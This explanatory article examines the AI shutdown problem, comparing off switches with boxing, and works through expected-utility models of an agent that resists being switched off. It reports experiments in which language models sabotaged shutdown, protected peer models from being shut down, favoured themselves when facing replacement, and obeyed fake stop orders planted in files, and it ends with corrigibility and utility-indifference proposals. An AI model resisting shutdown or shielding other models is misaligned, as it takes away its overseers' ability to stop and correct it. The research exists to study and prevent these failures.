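# Stopping a superintelligent AI agent instead of constraining it: the off switch as an alternative to boxing and handcuffing

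## What does it mean to stop an AI agent instead of constraining it?

In AI safety, an off switch is any means by which people outside an AI agent can halt it. It can be a button, a typed command, a date written into the agent's goals, or a technician who cuts the power to a data centre. Many proposals for keeping a very capable agent safe restrict what it can do while it runs. An off switch instead leaves the agent's abilities alone and lets people stop it when they no longer like what it is doing.

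An agent here means a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, for instance by running programs, placing orders or moving machinery. A superintelligent agent far exceeds people at nearly every task that matters for reaching its goals. In *How long before superintelligence?*, the essayist Tim Tyler used a similar definition, an agent "vastly smarter than a human in most domains", and used it to rule out companies. He argued that a company can beat any single person at some things but is not smart enough across a wide enough range of problems. People can constrain or stop a weak agent without much thought, but a superintelligent agent can study its constraints and off switch and plan around them.

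### How the agent chooses

To reason about machines more capable than any they can test, theorists borrow a model from economics. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

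$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability that the agent gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and *U(o)* is the utility of that outcome.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of kilograms of gold it digs up. It is certain to find 10 kilograms at one site. Another site has even odds of holding 30 kilograms or nothing, so digging there has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. The agent therefore digs at the second site. A village on that site would not change its choice, because its utility function counts only gold.

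Tyler writes in *Stopping Superintelligence* that a powerful enough gold-mining agent of this kind might turn the whole planet to rubble in its search for gold atoms. It would also strongly resist being switched off, because it would then mine less gold.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument for expecting a real machine to behave this way in his talk *AI and the Future of Human Morality* (2008). He relied on the expected utility theorem, which dates back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. According to the theorem, a rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function and a separate model of the world that it updates on new evidence. An agent that behaves in any other way can lose resources and get nothing in return. Omohundro's example is a person who prefers Palo Alto to San Francisco, San Francisco to Berkeley, and Berkeley to Palo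 Alto, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. He argued that a machine able to inspect and improve itself would have a reason to remove such flaws.

Today's AI agents fit the expected utility model loosely, because developers train them on data and feedback rather than writing a utility function into them. But the model makes the stopping problem precise. Whether an expected utility maximiser accepts shutdown depends on how the utility it assigns to shutdown compares with the utility it expects from carrying on.

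### Boxes, handcuffs and switches

Boxing means confining an agent so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, or not at all. A typical box is an isolated computer with tight limits on its inputs and outputs. Handcuffing lets the agent act in the world but limits its abilities, tools, speed or information. For example, a developer might deny an agent access to its own source code. Omohundro expected this to achieve little, because a goal-driven system would look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building an assistant robot to run the improved code.

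Both methods fall under what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on his book *Superintelligence*, defines this as avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do.

Boxes and handcuffs act all the time, and so they cost usefulness all the time. Put the gold miner in a box and it cannot dig. At best it can tell human geologists where to look. Let it out but allow it one excavator instead of fifty, and it produces less gold every day, including all the days on which it would have harmed nobody. (The loss is smaller for a system whose whole job is to answer questions, since such a system needs little contact with the world anyway.)

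An off switch doesn't limit the agent until someone uses it, so the miner keeps its fifty excavators and its full speed. But while a box protects the village even when everyone is asleep, an off switch works only if somebody is awake, notices the excavators turning towards the houses and acts before they get there.

A fixed guard around a factory saw blade prevents injuries automatically, while an emergency stop works only if someone recognises the danger and presses the button. Machinery safety standards therefore treat the emergency stop as a complement to the guard. The case for stopping a superintelligent agent instead of constraining it is that this priority should change, because constraints are too burdensome or fail too easily, and an off switch can be made good enough to rely on more. This is a strong claim, since the switch would have to work against an agent much more intelligent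 than any factory machine.

### The signal, the compliance and the cut-off

Stopping an AI agent has three parts, which can fail separately. People send a signal, the agent complies with it, and if the agent does not comply, people physically cut it off.

People can set the stop signal in advance. Tyler considered a machine that suspends its activities "after a specified time, or on request", and also mentioned one that switches itself off after completing a specified task. With a timer, people in effect send the signal when they build the machine. A request lets them decide later, which is more useful if they do not know in advance when things will go wrong, but they must then be able to make the request.

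The agent's part in being stopped is to comply. When the gold miner receives the order, it parks the excavators and lets the operators shut it down. It also has to call off its subagents, because shutting down the central computer doesn't help the village if a hired fleet keeps digging. Subagents are any other systems that the agent has built, copied or set to work for its own goals.

The cut-off does not require the agent to do anything. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced a commercial example for firms that run AI agents. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the tool ends a misbehaving agent's process, blocks it from launching again and cuts its access to the firm's network. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security firm, told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". In his view, the hard part is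 knowing which agent to stop, and knowing it in time. His objection concerns the decision to use the cut-off rather than the cut-off itself, since even a flawless one is no help if nobody uses it until the damage is done.

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It was still a proposal in late November, when Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

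Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that, under the bill, the secretary of homeland security would issue an emergency order and the company that operates the AI system would carry it out on its own machines. One event that could trigger an order is an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down.

The bill also blurs the line between stopping and handcuffing. An order could begin by limiting access, cutting computing power or removing a single capability, and go on to full shutdown only if the danger called for it. Anadolu describes this response as graduated. The early steps are handcuffs applied only when needed, and an agent running at a tenth of its speed has not stopped. It is still reasonable to group these steps with the off switch, because they too have no drawbacks and give no protection until they are used.

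### Cooperative and forced stops

There are two kinds of shutdown. In a cooperative stop, people send a signal and the agent complies because it has no motive to prevent the shutdown. A forced stop works whatever the agent wants, for example by cutting off its power, computing or access. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not obstruct people who correct it or shut it down, so a corrigible agent permits a cooperative stop.

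A cooperative stop depends on whether the designers have built an agent with no motive to resist being switched off. If they have, greater intelligence does not by itself give the agent a motive to resist. But it is hard to know whether they have succeeded, because an agent that is waiting for a better moment to resist may behave just as well in every test that people dare to run.

People can force an agent to stop without understanding what is going on inside it, which makes a forced stop the natural fallback when the designers have made a mistake. But they must control something the agent needs, and the agent must be unable to replace it or stop them from withdrawing it. This gets harder as the agent becomes more capable. A forced stop is therefore weakest against a very capable agent with a strong motive to keep running, which is also where it is most needed.

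Bostrom distinguishes capability control from motivation selection, the attempt to give an AI acceptable goals in the first place. The off switch doesn't fit neatly into either category. Designers who want the agent to cooperate with being stopped have to shape what it wants, though only on that narrow point, while a forced stop is capability control held in reserve. People who argue about "the off switch" without saying which kind they mean can easily misunderstand each other. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) complains that lawmakers have left it unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. These questions all concern a forced stop, whereas the early writing on the subject was about the cooperative kind.

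### Where the idea came from

Omohundro gave his talk on 19 March 2008 at a meeting of the World Transhumanist Association, a group interested in using technology to change the human condition. He described a chess machine with a utility function meant to make it harmless. The machine would run for one year, play the world champion and turn itself off. He then relayed Carl Shulman's objection that small doubts about reality might keep the machine running.

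Tyler replied in *Stopping Superintelligence*, the text of a video talk. The essay is undated, but Tyler had quoted it in a forum comment by June 2009, so he must have written it within about fifteen months of Omohundro's talk. He called Omohundro's analysis "sloppy", chiefly because designers can choose how much utility the machine assigns to being off. He concluded that building a superintelligent machine that switches itself off at a set time is "a reasonably tractable problem".

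Tyler was worried about badly chosen goals. He did not set out to replace boxes, and his essay does not argue against them. He considered building a machine that shares human values from the start, but he thought this would be hard to engineer and that rival projects less particular about their machine's exact goals would probably finish sooner. He also considered a mechanism that keeps updating the machine's utility function to match what people want, much as Isaac Asimov's robots obey each new command over the last. The difficulty is that superintelligent agents will naturally resist such changes.

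So Tyler turned to the simpler problem of making a machine that stops. He reasoned that if people can stop a misbehaving superintelligence, they can probably reprogram it and restart it, which gives them "a crude version of a machine intelligence with dynamically configurable goals". For him, stopping was a way to correct the machine's goals after it had started work.

The gold miner shows the appeal of an off switch. Its designers forgot to account for villages, but with a working off switch they can halt the machine when it heads for the first one, add the missing term to its utility function and restart it. They don't have to write down everything people value. They only have to specify "stop" correctly, which looks like a much smaller job. Tyler assumed, as he acknowledged, that engineers will be able to give a machine whatever utility function they choose. This is a large assumption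 for systems that learn their goals in training, and a cooperative stop built on his plan is only as reliable as the engineers' control over those goals.

The plan has other conditions, which Tyler mentions only briefly. People have to survive the first mistake in good enough shape to correct it, because switching the miner off does not repair the damage to a village. They must also work out what went wrong, or the restarted machine will make the same error somewhere else. And the new utility function must preserve the machine's willingness to stop, or people will not be able to correct it again.

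## Would a capable agent resist being switched off?

Tyler's plan for a machine that stops on request responds to the prediction that a capable agent will by default try to keep people from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death. Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives", including one towards self-preservation. He defined these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. He remarked that people fill in tax returns without having a drive to do so, because it averts trouble that would interfere with many other things they want.

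Bostrom's own version is the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in existence is one of these. An agent whose final goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it if it continues to exist, even if it places no value on its own survival.

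The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated why a capable agent might resist being switched off with a robot that has to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the longer passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that a sufficiently intelligent robot will understand that it fails if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch becomes part of its task. Russell thought this would happen with "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer stresses "more or less" because it leaves room for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to be off.

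### What resistance is worth to the agent

Suppose the gold miner has dug up 10 kilograms of gold when its operators decide to shut it down. It expects to have 100 kilograms if it keeps running, so being off is worth 10 to the miner and running is worth 100. Resisting would use up machinery and fuel worth 5 kilograms of gold and would succeed 90% of the time. If resistance fails, the miner is shut down anyway.

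$$EU(\text{resist}) = 0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 10 - 5 = 86 \qquad EU(\text{accept}) = 10$$

The miner resists, although its utility function has no term for survival. More generally, if running on is worth *R*, being off is worth *S*, and resistance costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an expected utility maximiser resists whenever

$$p\,(R-S) > c$$

For the miner, the left side is 0.9 × 90 = 81 and the right side is 5. It would still resist with a 6% chance of success. At 5%, resisting would be worth 9.5 and accepting 10, so the miner would let its operators shut it down. A weak agent and a strong one can therefore have the same goal but behave in opposite ways, and people who watch the weak one obey learn little about what the strong one will do. The prediction concerns capable agents because greater capability tends to raise *p* and lower *c*.

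Under the formula, an agent sometimes has no motive to resist. It may gain nothing by staying on if its task is finished or if something else will carry on its work. Bostrom observed that because software can copy itself, an agent need not care about any particular copy and may care more about the survival of its goals. A gold-mining program might let people switch off one computer while an identical program keeps digging, but resist being replaced by a program that digs for copper. Designers can also try to close the gap between *R* and *S* on purpose, as Tyler suggested.

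### How many goals is "almost any"?

Alexander Turner and colleagues made the claim precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They modelled the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over time.

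A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can switch off permanently, or it can stay on and settle in any one of three other states. It is patient, so only the reward in the state where it ends up matters. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states in every possible way, off gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the assignments. Each assignment that favours switching off can be turned into three that favour staying on, by swapping the reward for off with that of each other state in turn. With 99 other states instead of three, only one assignment in a hundred would favour switching off.

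Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries, because shutdown closes off nearly every option. The theorem assumes a finite world and a perfectly optimal agent. It also counts reward functions by reshuffling rewards among states, whereas developers choose goals for a reason. A goal that favours switching off at six o'clock may be rare by that count, but a developer could still choose it.

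Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to extend the result to trained agents. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out their argument and rejects its main assumption, that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that produces optimal behaviour in training. Under that assumption, the swapping argument works again when the agent faces a situation it never met in training, because for every reward function it might have learned that favours shutdown, at least one equally likely function, and possibly many, favours staying on.

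Thorstad objects that agents generalise from the situations they were trained on. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests can apply that lesson to new requests. This is a good reason to reject equal odds. Experiments are needed to find out how far the lesson carries, for instance to an order that arrives in the middle of a valuable project. Thorstad accepts that more training on shutdown requests might improve safety.

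J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2025) gives a less sweeping result than Turner's. Gallow asked how a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would act. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He found no general lean towards self-preservation, and concluded that instrumental reasoning supports Bostrom's fears about superintelligence only weakly. An agent that is off has no later choices, so the leanings he did find can still favour staying on in particular cases. Whether they do depends on the choices the agent faces, a condition missing from the bare claim that almost any goal favours survival.

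### Agents that care why people want them off

The sharpest disagreement is over what else the agent values. Bostrom's thesis is about whether survival helps with a given goal. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals, and that some, such as respecting people's wishes, could conflict with survival. Nobody can infer that the agent will resist without knowing what its goals are and how much each one matters to it. He also sees a further gap in using the argument to predict the end of humanity. Such a catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent that resists shutdown in everyday cases might still accept it if resisting would lead to catastrophe.

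Thorstad presses the same point against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024). Thornley considered an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. He proved that, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, it will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome of staying on. Thorstad replies that a request changes the agent's situation. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting in the street than not eat it, but drops it when told to.

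A request to stop could change an AI agent's choice in two ways. The agent might dislike defying requests, regardless of the consequences. This would violate Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button as long as the results are the same. Or the agent might treat the request as evidence about what will happen if it keeps running. Suppose the gold miner also values the villagers' welfare, and the stop order makes a disaster seem likely enough that the expected value of continuing to run falls from 100 to 8. Resisting is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 − 5 = 3.2, less than the 10 it gets by accepting shutdown.

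A miner that counts only gold would not change its mind, because an order to stop gives it no information about where the gold is. Its calculation is still 86 against 10. Thorstad recognises that his opponents can answer him by assuming an agent that cares little about what people want, but he thinks they have to defend that assumption. Both sides seem to share the burden, though, because anyone who plans to rely on an agent's concern for people has to show that the concern exists and is strong enough to outweigh the agent's other goals. Thorstad doesn't expect critics to deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that this supports conclusions about catastrophe.

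### Palisade's experiments

Conitzer mentions an early sign of such behaviour in video games. Researchers rewarded agents for curiosity and did not tell them to survive, but the agents still learned to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which had become too familiar to earn them much reward.

Language models are a more important case, because developers now build agents out of them. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok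 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

According to Thorstad, an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority over the current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% once they told it that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

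The results before the instruction don't surprise Thorstad, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also notes that the experiment involved a single kind of task and no serious harm, and that one model caused most of the remaining interference. The experiment does show that some leading models interfered with a shutdown that nobody had asked them to prevent, and that an instruction people might think sufficient can fail.

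Palisade Research's own explanation, given in its December 2025 fundraising post *Help keep AI under human control*, is that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. The post also concedes that most behavioural experiments of this sort are existence proofs, which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but tell researchers less than they would like about when and why it does so.

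In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that a language model controlling a physical robot resisted shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour, as they had before, but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

### Conflicting instructions

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rebuilt the maths test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They proposed a less dramatic explanation, that the model had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, and nobody had made clear which took priority.

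When the researchers gave Gemini only the shutdown message, it immediately ran the shutdown command in 7% of 1,000 runs. They counted anything other than instant compliance as failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early, so the other 93% should not be read as sabotage. When they warned the model in advance that it might receive such a message and must comply, compliance rose to 84%. It reached 100% when they also stated that complying took precedence over everything else and explained how to do it.

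Gemini still complied with shutdown 100% of the time when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown under the clarified instructions, in 500 runs each. If these models had a strong wish to survive, the threat of replacement should have made them resist.

Gemini's written reasoning also suggested confusion about the test. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply at once, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the version with the advance warning, this happened in 89% of the remaining failures. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers compared the test to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, which a player might well assume is part of the game.

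In a final check, the team sent the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is evidence against an innate wish to survive, which should cause resistance after the task as well as during it. The result is consistent with the instrumental argument, because once the problems are done, continuing to run is worth no more to the model than being off, and the formula therefore predicts compliance.

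Palisade's researchers reply that they never claimed to have found a survival drive. They too think the models resisted largely to finish their task, but they object that conflicting instructions don't explain everything. Some resistance persisted after quite explicit instructions, in Grok 4 for example, and it increased when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the developer's, where it would normally carry more authority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs, though they do not claim that their wording would work everywhere.

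A deeper disagreement emerged in the discussion below their post, where one of the researchers distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model from doing its current task. In the general kind, training has produced a model that seeks to preserve itself whatever task it is given. He considered the narrow kind much easier to fix, because people can write limits into the task and tell the model that those limits come first.

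A critic replied that the theory predicts this narrow kind of resistance. An agent doesn't need a lasting wish to survive if it can work out in each task that staying on would help. Telling it to accept shutdown rules out one unwanted step but leaves it free to discover others. The critic expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. The main question is therefore whether a plain instruction will continue to override this reasoning, and experiments on 2025 models could answer it only for those models.

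### When nobody has given the model a reason

Some tests remove the unfinished task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed models in a fictional company whose staff planned to replace them. According to results quoted by a commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, most models still interfered in a version where they had no explicit goal and the replacement would pursue the same aims as the old model.

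Neither explanation fits this result well. There was no task for shutdown to interrupt, and an agent that cared only about its goals should have accepted a successor that shared them. In their written reasoning, some models distrusted the description of the successor, some argued that their own removal must be bad for the company, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the behaviour came from a mixture of a real preference for survival, poor reasoning and suspicion about the set-up.

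*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca, 2026) measures a milder bias. In its test, 23 models decided whether to replace one piece of software with another. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. Because the facts were the same, any change of verdict had to come from the change of role. By this measure, most of the models favoured themselves in more than 40% of cases. As incumbents, they invented costs of switching that they dismissed as successors. The bias weakened when the instructions described the successor as a continuation of the model, much as Bostrom's remark about copies would suggest.

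Giving self-serving advice is very different from resisting a shutdown, and a model may argue for the incumbent because it is playing that role. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), in which a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios, states explicitly that a "keep" answer does not show that the model has an objective, motive or intention to preserve itself.

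### Protecting other models

An agent might also interfere when people try to shut down a different agent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) told models about their past dealings with another model and gave them tasks that affected whether it would be shut down, without asking them to protect it. All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, interfered in at least some conditions. They interfered even for a peer that had been uncooperative, and more often for a cooperative one, at rates of up to 99%. The models also protected themselves more when a peer was present.

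Potter and colleagues conclude that models can pursue goals that nobody assigned and that override the user's. Conflicting instructions alone don't explain this behavior, because the models had no task that required another model to survive.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication from later in 2026, supports part of the finding. It retested five of the models, with 50 runs in each condition, and again found in most scenarios that the models interfered more when they had better relations with the peer. The effect sizes were less consistent. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

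The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human colleague who faced dismissal instead of shutdown. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which makes solidarity among machines an unlikely explanation. The models may have learned a reluctance to harm colleagues from human examples and extended it to other AI systems, but the experiment didn't test where the behaviour comes from.

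Confusion doesn't seem to fully explain the interference either. When Kimi K2.5 interfered, its written reasoning almost always included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification, though another language model classified these passages and may have made errors. More reasoning increased interference in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

For an off switch, why agents protect one another matters less than whether they do. If they do, people cannot rely on one agent to shut down another or to report honestly on whether the other deserves to keep running. The gold miner's hired fleet might also interfere with a shutdown on the miner's behalf, even if the miner was willing to stop.

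### Stop orders in the middle of real work

Most of these tests use scenes that researchers wrote to provoke a failure. Anthropic (2026) describes its simulations from that summer, which covered models from six developers, as a search for misalignment under controlled conditions. Such a search can find a failure that would take years to appear in ordinary use, but its success rate is weak evidence of how often the failure would occur there.

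For *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, took recordings of coding agents at work, inserted a stop order at various points and let a model respond. Some recordings came from standard tests of programming skill and others from sessions with real developers. In the main experiment, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, the seven models tested rarely failed to comply, with failure rates of 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of programming tasks and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

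The results changed without the signature check. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers hid a fake stop order in a file or other data that the agent read while working. The correct response in that test was to keep working.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake order |
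|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine stop orders when it couldn't verify them and none when it could. It also stopped for only one of the 32 fake orders. This looks more like caution about who is giving the order than a desire to keep running. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost every genuine order, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones, so anyone able to slip text into its files could halt it.

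Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. The most common stated reason in those sessions was that the task came first. In one test, Kimi was ordered to stop because the budget was running out, and it treated this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

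These failures are milder than the ones Palisade reported. Most often the model kept working or asked to postpone the shutdown, and the researchers blocked any commands it tried to run. The low rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are encouraging, but the tests differ too much to show progress since o3 and GPT-5.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The programming tasks scored about 0.95 or higher on average. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to a reference set of transcripts from real use. So the sessions looked fairly natural to the judges, though this doesn't establish whether the tested models recognised them as tests.

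Biyani and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter for a superintelligent agent. They tested only whether models resist for the sake of goals they were given during the task, so a goal picked up in training might produce more resistance. They also measured only what a model does after the shutdown order arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the order would receive a perfect score.

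## How could an agent be built that does not mind being switched off?

The gold miner resists shutdown because it expects a utility of 100 from staying on and only 10 from being off. Since designers can choose the utility of being off, Tyler suggested keeping that value "dynamically equal to the expected utility of being switched on - at all times". He thought such a machine would have little objection to being switched off.

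### Making "off" worth as much as "on"

An expected utility maximiser already estimates what it will achieve if it keeps running, so that it can choose between plans. Tyler's proposal adds a rule that sets the value of being off equal to the current estimate. When the stop order reaches the miner, continuing to run is worth 100, so being off is now worth 100 too. Resisting still lowers the miner's utility by 5 and still succeeds 90% of the time.

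$$EU(\text{resist}) = 0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 100 - 5 = 95 \qquad EU(\text{accept}) = 100$$

The miner accepts, and would do so even if resistance were certain to succeed, because resisting would lose it 5 and gain it nothing. In the earlier inequality, *p(R − S) > c*, the left side is zero whenever *S* equals *R*, whatever *p* is. Greater capability therefore gives this agent no motive to resist, which is the main attraction of the idea. If *c* were also zero, though, the agent would have no reason to prefer accepting to resisting.

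The value the agent places on being off has to change with the value it expects from running on. Suppose the designers fix the value of being off at 100, and the miner strikes a rich seam that makes running on worth 300. Resisting is then worth 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 275, more than the 100 from complying, so the miner fights the order. If the seam runs dry and running on is worth only 40, the miner gains 60 from a shutdown, so it might drive its excavators at the village to frighten the operators into pressing the button.

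Tyler's other machine, which stops at a set time, needs a different utility function, one that ranks being off above running once that time comes. Suppose the miner gets 1,000 units of utility for being off after six o'clock and could never get that much from gold. It will shut itself down at six, and unlike an indifferent miner, it has a reason to keep its off switch working. But the timer doesn't help if the operators want to stop the miner at noon. The miner can get the 1,000 at six either way, so an early shutdown only loses it an afternoon's gold. The miner also has to be sure enough that six o'clock has come, so Shulman's objection about small doubts applies.

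An agent that prefers to be off may also shut itself down in a harmful way. Conitzer, whose proposed agent has shutdown as its main goal, warns that it might blow up the world to make sure it is off. If its goal were only to press its button, it might find a way to press it and keep running, so he suggests a combined goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down. Indifference avoids the danger of a harmful shutdown if the equality holds, because the agent never values being off more than running.

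### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong (2010) first expressed the idea mathematically in *Utility indifference*. An article of the same name in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, credits him with the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, although Tyler had described the same idea in words by June 2009.

Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would probably leave all three alone even if it defected, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

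Designers could try to set the utility of destruction equal to the utility of defection. But Armstrong noted that they would have to know what defection was worth to the AI, and if they knew that, they would rather set it to zero. His formula gets around this by working from the AI's own utility function. Let *X* be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if the result is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. The new utility function *v* is

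$$v(\omega)=\begin{cases}u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0) & \text{if } X=1 \text{ in } \omega\\ u(\omega) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *ω* is one complete way the world might go, and *u* is the original utility function. *E* is the set of worlds that share the history of *ω* up to the moment of *X*. *E₁* contains the worlds in *E* where the result is 1, and *E₀* contains those where it is 0. *U* is the probability-weighted average utility of a set of worlds.

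For the gold miner, let *X* = 1 mean shutdown. Suppose that after a rich strike, the miner averages 300 kilograms of gold in the worlds where it keeps running and 60 in the worlds where it shuts down. The formula subtracts 60 from the value of each shutdown world and adds 300, so a shutdown world with 70 kilograms is worth 310 and one with 50 kilograms is worth 290. Shutdown is now worth 300 on average, the same as continuing to run, but the miner still prefers a shutdown with more gold to one with less. After a poor strike, the averages would be lower and the correction would change with them, as Tyler wanted.

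Armstrong proved that an agent maximising *v* makes the same decisions before *X* whatever the probability of *X* = 1, so designers could make the explosion almost certain without changing the agent's plans. In the forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he considered making the AI believe that the explosion could not happen instead. This would have the same effect, but the AI would have to believe something impossible. It would still prefer to avoid the explosion, so it might act to change the belief.

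He also listed several practical worries. If the AI became certain before the event that *X* would not be 0, the calculation could divide zero by zero, which is one reason he preferred a quantum measurement. People probably could not sort all possible worlds into the right sets, and leaving the sorting to the AI could be dangerous. An AI that rewrites itself might also keep the formula but raise the value of defection in worlds where *X* never takes place.

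### What the agent should do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, sets out a fuller standard. A corrigible agent should at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should tend to repair it or at least report the fault. It should also preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself.

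They then studied the narrower problem of an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have a utility function for normal work, *U_N*, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, *U_S*. They want to combine the two into a function *U* that meets five demands:

1. *U* must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *U* must not give it an incentive to prevent the press.
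3. *U* must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. *U* must give it an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise *U_N*.

Later writers have required less of the agent. Thornley keeps only the requirements that it shut down on command and not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

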